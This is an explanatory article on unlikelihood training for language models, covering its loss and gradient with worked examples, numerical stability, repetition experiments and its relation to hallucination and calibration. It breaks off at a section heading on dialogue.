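# Unlikelihood training in language models: how it discourages unwanted text, and how it is used as a baseline in work on calibration and hallucination

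## What likelihood training teaches a model, and what it leaves unpunished

Ordinary training only raises the probability of each word that appears in a language model's training text. Unlikelihood training adds a penalty that lowers the probability of chosen words the model should not produce. *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method to stop models from repeating themselves. Other researchers later used it to reduce contradictions and factual errors, and some use it as a baseline when they study whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

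### From scores to probabilities

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the full list of tokens is the vocabulary. The network computes a raw score, or logit, for each token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results, so they are all positive and add up to one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

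The probability of a longer text is a product. If the text goes on with "all", and the model then gives "the" a probability of 0.77, the pair "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. In general,

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before position $t$. One very improbable token is therefore enough to make a whole sentence improbable.

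Likelihood training (also called maximum likelihood or cross-entropy training) adjusts the network's weights to make the training text more probable. The loss at each position is $-\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. If the text above continues with "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or 0.82. If it continues with "that", the loss is 2.53. At every position the model receives the true preceding text, even if it would have written something different.

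### Harmless and damaging alternatives

Only the observed token's probability appears in that loss, but the softmax ties it to the other tokens. Because the probabilities must sum to one, raising the observed token's probability lowers the total probability of the rest. One training step pushes the observed token's logit up in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is its probability, and pushes every other logit down in proportion to that token's own probability.

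For concreteness, suppose a model is learning to summarise a news story in which a company's profits increased, and the reference summary begins "Profits rose". After "Profits", the model's probabilities (invented for this example, with a vocabulary of four) might look like this:

| Next token | Probability | Push on the logit | Probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| rose (observed) | 0.50 | +0.50 | 0.66 |
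| climbed | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.13 |
| fell | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.13 |
| the | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.07 |

The last column shows the probabilities after adding each push to its logit once and recomputing the softmax. A real update changes weights that all tokens share, so the logits wouldn't move by exactly these amounts. "Climbed" and "fell" lose the same amount, even though "climbed" would have made an equally good summary and "fell" reverses the meaning. The loss also doesn't depend on how the model divides the leftover probability. With "rose" at 0.50, the loss is 0.69 whether the model gives 0.39 to "climbed" and 0.01 to "fell" or the other way round.

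*EMO* (Ren, Wu and Zhu, 2023) describes likelihood training as treating all unobserved tokens as "equally incorrect". More precisely, training pushes down harder on tokens to which the model assigns higher probability, but it pushes down a synonym as hard as a falsehood with the same probability.

With unlimited text, "climbed" would follow such a story about as often as writers choose it, "fell" would hardly ever follow, and the model would learn the difference. This is because minimising the likelihood loss is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, between the data and the model, as *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) sets out. Real corpora are far too small for this. In *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation*, Nguyen (2021) points out, for older models that estimate probabilities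 by counting, that no dataset holds enough examples of every long sequence. Most long contexts occur once, with one continuation, so the model has to learn the difference between "climbed" and "fell" from similar contexts.

Likelihood training also penalizes small errors only slightly. A model that gives 0.99 to the observed token and 0.01 to a damaging one has a loss of only 0.01 at that position. But if it gave 0.01 to damaging tokens at each of 100 positions and sampled tokens according to their probabilities, about 63% of its 100-token texts would contain at least one. As a remedy, Ren and colleagues propose a loss that penalizes each wrong token according to its distance in meaning from the observed one. Unlikelihood training is a blunter method in which someone selects particular tokens and the loss lowers their probability.

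### Perplexity and decoding

Researchers usually measure how well a model predicts text by its perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens. Lower is better, but because perplexity is calculated from the same loss, it misses the same problems. Nguyen gives the example of a chatbot that promises a shop will be open at the weekend and immediately adds that it will be closed on Saturday, a contradiction that perplexity does not detect. Good writing can also receive a worse score, since "she takes the yacht to school" has a higher perplexity than the same sentence with "bus".

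A decoding method generates text by choosing tokens according to the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial texts, extends each with every token in the vocabulary, and retains the extensions with the best total scores. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. Common variants restrict the draw to the *k* most probable tokens (top-*k*) or to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total (nucleus sampling). Another variant divides the logits by a "temperature" before the softmax. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95.

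The decoding method largely determines which of a model's flaws a user sees. Greedy decoding tends to produce generic, repetitive text. Sampling avoids much of that, but it occasionally picks an odd token, because there are many such tokens and their small probabilities add up.

### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Developers pretrain a model on very large amounts of text, then fine-tune it by continuing training on a smaller dataset chosen for some purpose. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions commonly uses the same likelihood loss as pretraining, so it also treats "climbed" and "fell" alike.

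Full fine-tuning changes every weight in the model, which is computationally demanding. Low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced, freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. It replaces a weight matrix $W_0$ with $W_0 + BA$ and trains only the thin matrices $B$ and $A$. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 8 as a typical size for the thin side of each matrix and 4,096 as a possible width for the original. For a square matrix of that width, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. LoRA doesn't dictate the loss, so it works with or without an unlikelihood penalty.

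### Hallucination and calibration

A hallucination is generated content that is false or that the source text does not support. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Calibration is how closely a model's stated or implied confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, about 70% of them are correct.

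Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would produce such errors even from a corpus with no errors in it. Their proof turns the model into a classifier, which labels a plausible statement valid if the model gives it more than a threshold probability. They test this classifier on an even mixture of valid statements from the training distribution and randomly chosen errors, and show that

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|} - \delta .$$

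Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the classifier's error rate ("iiv" is short for "Is-It-Valid"). $|\mathcal V|$ and $|\mathcal E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. The last term, $\delta$, is the gap between the model and the data in the total probability they give to statements above the threshold, which Kalai and colleagues treat as a measure of miscalibration. The bound is high for birthdays because they follow no pattern, so no classifier can do well on those missing from the training data, and because each person has 364 wrong dates for one right one. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

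This result does not make every hallucination inevitable. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved an earlier version of it in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, and found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors about facts that recur in the corpus or about systematic matters such as arithmetic.

The inequality matters for any method that suppresses false text after pretraining. Where the facts are unlearnable and wrong answers far outnumber right ones, the error rate can fall well below the bound only if $\delta$ grows. For example, a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it no longer matches the text it learned from. A penalty on hallucinations may therefore worsen calibration as measured by $\delta$. This measure is narrow, because $\delta$ is also zero for a model that spreads its probability evenly over all plausible statements and has learned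 nothing about which are true. The theorem therefore does not establish how a penalty affects the confidence attached to individual answers.

### Negative training and the origin of the method

Training against wrong outputs is older than today's language models. Welleck and colleagues classify their method as structured prediction, in which a model learns to score whole outputs, such as sentences. Structured prediction algorithms such as Michael Collins's 2002 structured perceptron raise the score of the true output and lower the scores of negative examples, which often come from the model itself.

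The method most similar to unlikelihood training appeared a few months before it, in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation* (He and Glass, 2019). He and Glass worked with small recurrent networks that read one turn of a conversation and generate a reply. They searched a trained model for bad replies, then updated the weights to lower the log-probability of each one, the reverse of likelihood training. Preliminary experiments showed that these updates had to be balanced, so they mixed in ordinary likelihood updates on normal conversations.

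One of He and Glass's targets was malicious replies. They wrote a list of 500 hostile sentences and used a search algorithm to find user inputs that made the model assign those sentences high probability. A sentence counted as a "hit" if the model gave its words more probability than it gave, on average, to the words of real replies, whether or not the chatbot actually produced the sentence. On a corpus of conversations about the Ubuntu operating system, negative training cut the hit rate on the listed sentences from 16.4% to 0%. On 500 similar sentences not used in training, the rate fell from 12.6% to 2%, and it reached 0% once He and Glass added paraphrases to the training list. With the paraphrases, perplexity rose from 59.5 to 62.1. The effect carried over less well on Switchboard, another conversation dataset, where the hit rate on sentences not used in training fell from 27.6% to 13.4%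 without paraphrases and to 2.6% with them.

They also targeted stock replies such as "I don't know". The training procedure counted the model's recent replies and penalised any that came up too often. On Switchboard, the most common reply made up 37.4% of the original model's output. With the strictest setting, this fell to 9.8%, close to the 10.0% in the human conversations. Human judges preferred the retrained model's replies more often than the original's, although many comparisons were ties. The more varied replies were not reliably more relevant, and some had nothing to do with what the user had said.

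A penalty on a whole reply needs some way of finding the part at fault, because it also falls on harmless words. Penalising "i hate you" also penalises "i", "you" and the marker that ends a sentence, and common words sometimes became improbable in ordinary text as a result. In the experiments on stock replies, where every penalised reply contained the end marker, the model began to ramble ungrammatically, apparently because the marker had become too improbable. For the malicious replies, He and Glass exempted seven very common items from the penalty. For the stock replies, they cut the penalty on the end marker to a tenth, since removing that penalty altogether made the replies extremely short.

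Welleck and colleagues published their paper in August 2019 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2020. They cite negative training as a variant in the same family, but their penalty applies to individual tokens, called "negative candidates", and has a different formula from He and Glass's reversed likelihood. It was meant to reduce repetition and the overuse of common words. They attributed much of both problems to the likelihood loss. Greedy decoding and beam search depend on which tokens rank highest, while the loss depends on the probability of the observed token, whatever its rank. The loss also trains the model only to predict the next token of human text, so training does not correct the errors that build up when the model continues its own text.

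"Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training" acknowledges other possible causes of degeneration that earlier researchers had proposed, including the Transformer (the network design behind most current language models) and some intrinsic property of human language. Its main evidence that the training loss is the cause is that degeneration eases when the loss changes. This is good evidence that changing the loss helps, but weaker evidence that the original loss caused the problem, since a penalty on repeats should reduce them whatever their cause. The paper does not aim to improve calibration. It evaluates models by repetition, range of vocabulary, perplexity, next-token accuracy and human preference, and does not test whether their confidence matches their accuracy.

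## The unlikelihood loss and its gradient

At each position in a text, unlikelihood training needs a set of tokens that the model should not produce there. These are the negative candidates, and the unlikelihood loss for a set $\mathcal C$ of them is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{UL}}=-\sum_{c\in\mathcal C}\log\bigl(1-p(c\mid x_{<t})\bigr).$$

Since $1-p(c)$ is the probability that the next token is not $c$, each term is the ordinary likelihood loss for the event "not $c$". The term is zero if the model gives the candidate no probability, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches one. A candidate with probability 0.01 adds 0.01 to the loss, one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.99 adds 4.61.

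The formula contains no information about which token should appear instead. Welleck and colleagues therefore add it to the likelihood loss at the same position:

$$\mathcal L=-\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\;-\;\alpha\sum_{c\in\mathcal C}\log\bigl(1-p(c\mid x_{<t})\bigr).$$

The weight α sets how much the penalty counts relative to the likelihood term, and α = 0 gives plain likelihood training. The candidate set must exclude the observed token $x_t$, or the two terms would push its probability in opposite directions. The loss has the same form whether a simple rule, a human annotator or another model picks the candidates.

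This is the token-level version. In the sequence-level version, the model writes a continuation during training, and the penalty applies to tokens in that continuation. Those positions have no human-written token to reward, so the loss there consists only of the penalty. Training alternates between these updates and ordinary ones on human text.

### The gradient for one candidate

Training moves each logit in the direction that lowers the loss, so the push on a logit is minus the derivative of the loss with respect to it. Here $a_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $p_i$ is its probability, and $p_{\text{neg}}$ is the probability of a single negative candidate.

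The candidate's probability depends on every logit, because the softmax divides by a sum over the whole vocabulary:

$$\frac{\partial p_{\text{neg}}}{\partial a_{\text{neg}}}=p_{\text{neg}}(1-p_{\text{neg}}),\qquad \frac{\partial p_{\text{neg}}}{\partial a_i}=-p_{\text{neg}}\,p_i\quad(i\neq\text{neg}).$$

Raising the candidate's own logit makes it more probable, and raising any other logit makes it less probable. The penalty $-\log(1-p_{\text{neg}})$ has the derivative $1/(1-p_{\text{neg}})$ with respect to $p_{\text{neg}}$. Multiplying the two and reversing the sign gives the penalty's push, before weighting by α:

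- on the candidate's logit, $-p_{\text{neg}}$;
- on every other logit, $+p_i\,\dfrac{p_{\text{neg}}}{1-p_{\text{neg}}}$.

The factor $1-p_{\text{neg}}$ cancels for the candidate but not for the other tokens.

The likelihood term adds its usual pushes, $1-p_*$ upwards on the observed token, where $p_*$ is that token's probability, and $p_i$ downwards on every other token. Adding α times the penalty's push gives the full result, which matches the derivation in Welleck and colleagues' appendix:

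| Token | Push on its logit |
|---|---|
| Observed token | $1-p_*\left(1-\alpha\,\dfrac{p_{\text{neg}}}{1-p_{\text{neg}}}\right)$ |
| Negative candidate | $-(1+\alpha)\,p_{\text{neg}}$ |
| Any other token | $-p_i\left(1-\alpha\,\dfrac{p_{\text{neg}}}{1-p_{\text{neg}}}\right)$ |

The penalty multiplies the usual downward push on a candidate token by 1 + α, so α = 1 doubles it. For a candidate with probability 0.01, the push changes from −0.01 to −0.02, so the penalty does little about damaging tokens that are already rare. It matters most when the model gives a bad token a high probability. The reversed likelihood loss that He and Glass used pushes hardest on the rare tokens instead.

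The same formula is easier to interpret if we remove the candidate from the model's distribution and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one. Each remaining token then has probability $q_i=p_i/(1-p_{\text{neg}})$, and the candidate has $q_{\text{neg}}=0$. The penalty's push on every token, including the candidate, is $q_i-p_i$. The likelihood push has the same form, but its target puts all the probability on the observed token. At each training step, the penalty therefore acts like likelihood training towards the model's current distribution with the candidate removed, and it provides no other information about what should replace the candidate.

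### A worked example

This example again uses the summary of a story about rising profits, which should begin "Profits rose". This time the model gives "fell" a probability of 0.60, "fell" is the negative candidate, and α is 1. The probabilities are invented, and the pushes are calculated from the formulas above.

| Next token | Probability | Push from likelihood | Push from penalty | Total push |
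|---|---|---|---|---|
| rose (observed) | 0.20 | +0.80 | +0.30 | +1.10 |
| fell (candidate) | 0.60 | −0.60 | −0.60 | −1.20 |
| climbed | 0.15 | −0.15 | +0.225 | +0.075 |
| sank | 0.05 | −0.05 | +0.075 | +0.025 |

The first two rows show the desired effect, with the logit of "rose" increasing faster and the logit of "fell" decreasing twice as fast as under likelihood training. But the logits of "climbed" and "sank", which likelihood training pushes down, now increase.

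This happens because the penalty lowers its loss both by reducing the candidate's logit and by raising the logits of all other tokens. The upward push on the other tokens contains the factor $p_{\text{neg}}/(1-p_{\text{neg}})$, which is 0.60/0.40 = 1.5 here. The bracket in the formula therefore becomes 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the usual downward push on those tokens becomes an upward one.

When α = 1, the sign changes once $p_{\text{neg}}$ exceeds 0.5, as Welleck and colleagues noted in the original paper. *DisCup* (2022), which applies the unlikelihood objective to controllable text generation, gives the same threshold. For other values of α, *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples* (2024) gives the threshold as 1/(1 + α), in different notation. The threshold is therefore 0.67 when α = 0.5 and 0.33 when α = 2.

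The analysis so far concerns logits, but a token's logit and probability can move in opposite directions. For a small step, a token becomes more probable if its logit rises by more than the average change across all tokens, weighted by their probabilities. In the example, that average is negative even under plain likelihood training, because "fell" has a high probability and its logit drops a lot. Suppose each logit moves by a tenth of its push. Likelihood training alone raises "climbed" from 0.150 to 0.151 and "sank" from 0.050 to 0.051. With the penalty, they reach 0.158 and 0.052. The other tokens can therefore gain a little probability even below the threshold, and the penalty increases that gain.

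### Is the rise of other tokens a problem?

In *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) divide the vocabulary into the observed token, the negative candidates and "irrelevant" tokens. They consider it a defect that unlikelihood training promotes the irrelevant tokens, which may then appear as repeats themselves. Their analysis covers the penalty term without the likelihood term, and the penalty alone does raise every non-candidate logit, whatever the candidate's probability. In the combined objective, the likelihood term outweighs this effect on irrelevant tokens until the candidate's probability passes the threshold.

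Other researchers seek this effect deliberately. In *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply the penalty to wrong solutions to which a model assigns high probability. They say they want to move probability from the wrong reasoning to alternatives that might be correct, so that later reinforcement learning can draw on more varied solutions.

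The formula supports part of each position. The penalty pushes up the other tokens in proportion to the probabilities the model already gives them. "Climbed" receives three times the push of "sank" because it was three times as probable, regardless of which is true. If the model had given "sank" the higher probability, the penalty on "fell" would mostly have promoted another word for the same mistake. Whether the redistribution helps depends on how well the model ranks the remaining tokens, and a model that puts 0.60 on a falsehood may not rank the rest well. The remedy is to list "sank" as a candidate for the penalty too, though this adds a complication.

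I think the earlier objection about the observed token is mistaken, though understandable.

 *Straight to the Gradient* is the source, and the argument runs as follows.

*Straight to the Gradient* (2021), which proposes a rival training method, notes in an appendix that with α = 1 and a candidate probability above 0.5, the gradient at the observed token has size $1+|m|\,p_*$, where $m$ is the bracket in the table of pushes. In the example, that is 1 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 1.10. The paper concludes that the model will lower $p_*$ to shrink the gradient. But training minimises the loss, not the size of the gradient. The push on "rose" is +1.10, so its logit increases faster than under likelihood training.

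### Several candidates

With more than one candidate, each has its own penalty term, and each term pushes up every token except its own candidate. That includes the other candidates. Adding the terms gives the penalty's push on a candidate $c$:

$$-p_c\left(1-\sum_{c'\neq c}\frac{p_{c'}}{1-p_{c'}}\right),$$

where the sum runs over the other candidates. Tokens outside the set receive $+p_i\sum_{c}p_c/(1-p_c)$, as before but with one contribution from each candidate.

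Suppose the candidates are now "fell" at 0.60 and "sank" at 0.05. The term for "sank" pushes its logit down by 0.05. The term for "fell" pulls towards a distribution without "fell", in which "sank" would have a probability of 0.05/0.40 = 0.125, so it pushes the logit of "sank" up by 0.125 − 0.05 = 0.075. Together, the two terms raise that logit by 0.025α. Likelihood training contributes −0.05, so at α = 1 the total is −0.025, and the logit of "sank", an unwanted token, falls half as fast as it would without the penalty.

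Jiang and colleagues published the general form of this criticism, which is that the objective doesn't reliably suppress a negative token because the result depends on the other negative tokens. The numbers here are calculated from the formula, not taken from their work.

Adding "sank" to the candidate set makes its logit fall by 0.025 instead of rising by 0.025. Adding a token to the set always lowers the push on its logit by α times its probability, but a much more probable candidate can raise the push by more than that. If "fell" had probability 0.80, the penalty would push the logit of "sank" up by 0.15, and the logit would still rise by 0.10 after the likelihood term is included. With α = 1, the total push on a candidate's logit can be positive only if another candidate has more than half of the probability.

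In their appendix, Welleck and colleagues treat several candidates by splitting the objective into one piece per candidate. They correctly note that each piece has the single-candidate gradient, with α multiplied by the number of candidates. This makes the interaction between candidates hard to notice, because it appears only when one averages the pieces, since a token that is the candidate in one piece is an "other token" in the rest.

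This problem can arise in the original token-level method, which uses all earlier tokens in the text as candidates, except the observed next token. There are usually many candidates, and one may well dominate. As the dominant candidate loses probability, it pushes the others up less, and they start to fall too. The sequence-level method avoids this problem because it has at most one candidate per position.

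Jiang and colleagues propose a loss that avoids both effects:

$$\log\Bigl(1+\sum_{c\in\mathcal C}e^{\,a_c-a_*}\Bigr),$$

where $a_*$ is the observed token's logit. It depends only on the gaps between the candidates' logits and the observed token's, so it always pushes candidates down and leaves all other logits alone. They add it to the likelihood loss, and in their experiments it reduced repetition more than unlikelihood training did.

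### Numerical stability

The factor $p_{\text{neg}}/(1-p_{\text{neg}})$ looks as if it could destabilize training, because it grows rapidly as $p_{\text{neg}}$ approaches 1. It is 99 when $p_{\text{neg}}$ is 0.99 and 9,999 when $p_{\text{neg}}$ is 0.9999. Mu and colleagues attribute unstable training to this factor and give it as a reason to keep α small.

In exact arithmetic, however, the pushes stay bounded. The factor multiplies the probabilities of the other tokens, which sum to only $1-p_{\text{neg}}$, so the upward pushes sum to $p_{\text{neg}}$, which is less than one. For a candidate at 0.9999, the penalty pushes its logit down by 0.9999α and divides an equal upward push among the rest of the vocabulary. With several candidates, the upward push on any one of them cannot exceed the combined probability of the others, although Jiang and colleagues state no limit.

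The factor can cause trouble in practice because computers round numbers. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, any probability above about 0.998 rounds to 1. The program then takes the logarithm of zero and gets an infinite loss. The gradient becomes infinity times zero, which is undefined, and one undefined value can ruin the whole update. With 32-bit numbers, this happens only when the probability is much closer to 1.

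One simple fix replaces $1-p$ with a small constant, such as 0.00001, whenever it falls below that constant. The loss stays finite, but a constant has no gradient, so the penalty stops acting on precisely those candidates of which the model is most certain. A better fix computes the loss from the logits and never forms $1-p$:

$$-\log(1-p_{\text{neg}})=\log\sum_{j}e^{a_j}-\log\sum_{j\neq\text{neg}}e^{a_j}.$$

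Standard software evaluates both terms safely by subtracting the largest logit before exponentiating. If the candidate's logit is 30 above that of its only rival, the formula correctly returns a loss of about 30. A 32-bit program that computes $1-p$ directly gets zero, and the logarithm of zero is not finite.

### What α controls

In the token-level objective, α determines how much harder training pushes down the candidates' logits and how probable a candidate must be before the other logits rise. It doesn't select which tokens to penalise or set a target probability for them.

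*Straight to the Gradient* reports what happens as α increases. The experiment fine-tuned GPT-2 medium, an early OpenAI language model, on Wikipedia articles and had it continue passages with greedy decoding. These are averages over three runs on the validation set:

| α | Perplexity | Repeated three-word sequences | Distinct words used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (likelihood only) | 13.17 | 42.8% | 16,710 |
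| 0.5 | 14.91 | 34.8% | 18,020 |
| 1.0 | 16.52 | 28.9% | 19,140 |
| 1.5 | 19.63 | 20.5% | 22,000 |
| Human text | – | 3.2% | 27,630 |

Each increase in the weight reduced repetition and raised perplexity. Going from 1.0 to 1.5 raised perplexity nearly twice as much as either earlier increase, for a similar fall in repetition.

A sensible value of α in one setup can be far too large in another. Mu and colleagues use α = 0.0001. They train on correct solutions from a stronger model and, separately, penalise every token of 50,000 wrong solutions, which they chose because the model assigned them high probability. Such a setup calls for a small weight even if gradients don't explode. On a token with a probability of 0.9, likelihood training pushes the logit up by only 0.1, while the penalty pushes it down by 0.9. High-probability text therefore produces weak likelihood updates and strong penalty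 updates. Many of the penalised tokens must also be harmless, since a wrong solution contains plenty of correct steps and ordinary words.

Their tests of larger weights used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. With α = 0.0001, the model solved 35.4% of the 2024 problems and 26.7% of the 2025 problems on a single attempt. Accuracy fell to 26.7% and 15.0% with α = 0.0003, but was 30.2% and 24.8% with α = 0.0005, so it did not decline steadily as the weight increased. The same training with no penalty scored 35.0% and 27.1%, about the same as the best of the three weights, α = 0.0001.

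When training alternates between penalty updates and likelihood updates, the frequency of penalty updates affects the penalty's strength much as α does. Welleck and colleagues used each kind for half of the updates in their sequence-level training. In *Implicit Unlikelihood Training*, Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin (2021) compared penalty updates at rates of 0.5 and 0.25 on the small GPT-2 model. Perplexity was 18.8 at the lower rate and 19.4 at the higher. The share of repeated four-token sequences under greedy decoding was almost identical, at 5.5% and 5.6%, although it varied considerably between runs.

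## Penalising repetition and overused words: the effect on fluency

In one of the examples of looping that Welleck and colleagues give, a likelihood-trained model continued a passage about an impending crash by repeating "We're going to crash" to the end of its output. A model they trained with the penalty repeated no four-word sequences, but its continuation changed the scene to a naval battle with an order to abandon ship.

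The main experiments on repetition date from 2019 to 2022 and used GPT-2 or models of a similar generation. The repetition rates were measured on those models under particular decoding methods, so they are poor evidence about today's chatbots. Mu and colleagues used the same loss in 2026, but to penalise wrong mathematical solutions.

### Measuring repetition

The usual measure counts n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive tokens:

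$$\text{seq-rep-}n = 1-\frac{\text{number of distinct } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}.$$

A continuation of 100 tokens contains 97 four-token runs. If it repeats one five-token phrase throughout, only five of those runs are distinct, so its repetition score is 1 − 5/97, or 95%. On validation text, Welleck and colleagues found an average score of 43% for a likelihood-trained model with greedy decoding and 0.5% for human writing.

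They also measured repetition in single predictions, where the model is given human text and predicts the most probable next word at every position. The predicted word had already occurred in the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the words in the human text. People reuse words constantly, so a good model should too. The predictions also covered only 11,600 distinct words over the validation text, while the human text contained 18,900.

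### Two ways of choosing what to penalise

In the token-level method, the negative candidates are all the earlier tokens in the training text, except the correct next one. Suppose the text is "Profits rose because sales rose in Asia". When the model has to predict the second "rose", the candidates are "Profits", "because" and "sales". The word "rose" also appears earlier, but it is not penalised here because it is the correct next word. One position later, where the correct word is "in", "rose" becomes a candidate.

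This rule needs no annotation. It also discourages overused words, because common words such as "the" have nearly always appeared already, so they are candidates for the penalty almost everywhere they would be wrong. But the rule is crude because it ignores how recently a word appeared. Welleck and colleagues trained on sequences of 1,536 tokens, so a word from a thousand tokens earlier counts as much as one just before it. Jiang and colleagues object that such a large candidate set adds a lot of noise.

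The token-level method has another limitation, which is that it only ever applies to human text. Human text hardly ever loops, so the model never meets the situation in which its own repetition gets out of hand. The sequence-level method creates that situation during training:

1. Take 50 tokens of training text as a prompt.
2. Let the model continue it for 100 tokens with greedy decoding.
3. Mark every generated token that belongs to an n-gram which has already appeared.
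4. Apply the penalty to the marked tokens.

If the model writes "We're going to crash" twice, the penalty applies only to the second sentence. Between updates that apply this penalty, training continues with the model's original loss, which may include the token-level penalty. Generating text during training is slow, but Welleck and colleagues needed only 1,500 updates in total, after initial training of up to 150,000 updates.

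### Results on Wikipedia text

Their main experiment used a 16-layer Transformer and Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles totalling over 100 million words. They trained one model with the likelihood loss and one with the token-level penalty, then fine-tuned each with the sequence-level penalty. The table gives their results on the test set, with beam search keeping ten partial texts at a time.

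| Training | Perplexity | Repeated four-word sequences, greedy | Repeated four-word sequences, beam | Distinct words, greedy | Distinct words, beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 25.64 | 44.2% | 52.3% | 10,800 | 9,500 |
| Token-level penalty | 26.91 | 28.3% | 33.6% | 13,200 | 11,700 |
| Sequence-level penalty | 25.42 | 13.7% | 1.9% | 13,100 | 18,300 |
| Both penalties | 26.72 | 5.8% | 1.3% | 15,400 | 19,100 |
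| Human text | – | 0.6% | 0.6% | 19,800 | 19,800 |

The sequence-level penalty reduced repetition far more than the token-level penalty did. Perplexity also fell slightly, perhaps because half of the extra updates were ordinary likelihood training. Next-word accuracy stayed between 39% and 40% for all four models.

Welleck and colleagues report a 97% reduction in repetition, comparing their best model under beam search with the original model under greedy decoding. This mismatch makes little difference, since the reduction is 98% when both models use beam search. It is 87% when both use greedy decoding.

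After human text, the likelihood-trained model's first choice for the next word was a repeat 62.7% of the time on the test set. The token-level penalty lowered this to 57.7%, but the sequence-level penalty alone only lowered it to 60.9%. When Lagutin and colleagues later fine-tuned GPT-2 medium with a sequence-level penalty, the rate barely changed, from 48.9% to 48.8%. The sequence-level penalty therefore seems to break up loops in the model's own writing while barely changing which word the model ranks first after human text. Perplexity on human text is a weak check for damage from this penalty, because the penalty acts on text the model generates.

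When Welleck and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 medium on Wikipedia articles with the sequence-level penalty, its perplexity was about 17% worse than when they fine-tuned it on the same articles with likelihood alone (18.49, against 15.82). The penalty may not account for the whole gap, because the two runs used different batch sizes. Repetition under greedy decoding was 4.2% with the penalty and 46.0% without it. They describe language modelling quality as maintained, and the penalised model did have lower perplexity than the original GPT-2 (20.75), but training on Wikipedia articles lowers perplexity on Wikipedia articles by itself.

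### Does it matter which tokens the penalty hits?

In an appendix experiment, Welleck and colleagues penalised a random 10% of the tokens that the model generated, instead of the repeated ones. Repetition under greedy decoding on the validation set still fell from 42.9% to 25.3%. Penalising actual repeats reduced it to 13.0%, so choosing the right tokens helped, but much of the improvement came without targeting repeats.

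This may be because the penalty's gradient pushes a candidate's logit down in proportion to the candidate's probability, and a model in a loop usually assigns a very high probability to the next token. Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-2 assigned higher and higher probabilities to its own tokens as a continuation went on and repeats accumulated. Random penalties would therefore affect loops most, because loops contain the most confident predictions.

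Penalising a larger share of tokens at random did not help with greedy decoding. When the penalty covered 90% of the generated tokens, repetition was 43.4%, slightly higher than with no penalty, and the number of distinct words fell from 10,600 to 5,300. With beam search, repetition fell from 49.5% to 23.1%. Welleck and colleagues did not explain why the two decoding methods gave different results.

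### Human judgements

Welleck and colleagues showed crowdworkers a prompt with two continuations and asked which was more natural. The unlikelihood models generated their continuations with beam search. The competing methods included nucleus sampling and beam blocking, which prevents the decoder from producing any four-word sequence twice. Both leave the likelihood-trained model unchanged.

| Comparison | Crowdworkers (wins–losses) | Experts (wins–losses) |
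|---|---|---|
| Token-level penalty against likelihood only | 17–13 | – |
| Sequence-level penalty against likelihood only | 41–17* | – |
| Both penalties against likelihood only | 41–9* | – |
| Both penalties against nucleus sampling | 47–33 | 30–6* |
| Both penalties against beam blocking | 50–34 | 25–9* |
| Human text against both penalties | 46–26* | – |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant result. Readers clearly preferred the sequence-level models to a likelihood-trained model with beam search, but that model is a weak baseline because more than half of its four-word sequences were repeats. Crowdworkers' preference for the sequence-level models over the two decoding methods was small enough to be due to chance. Welleck and colleagues call the improvement over these methods significant in their introduction, but this is true only for the experts, a group of language-processing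 researchers who made 36 judgements in one comparison and 34 in the other.

The selection of crowdworkers may also have favoured the penalty. Each had to pass two test questions by preferring human text to the greedy baseline's output, and 61% failed at least one. In one question, the wrong answer repeated a sentence about a film critic several times. This filter removes careless workers, but it probably also keeps those most bothered by repetition.

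### Copying and repetition in dialogue

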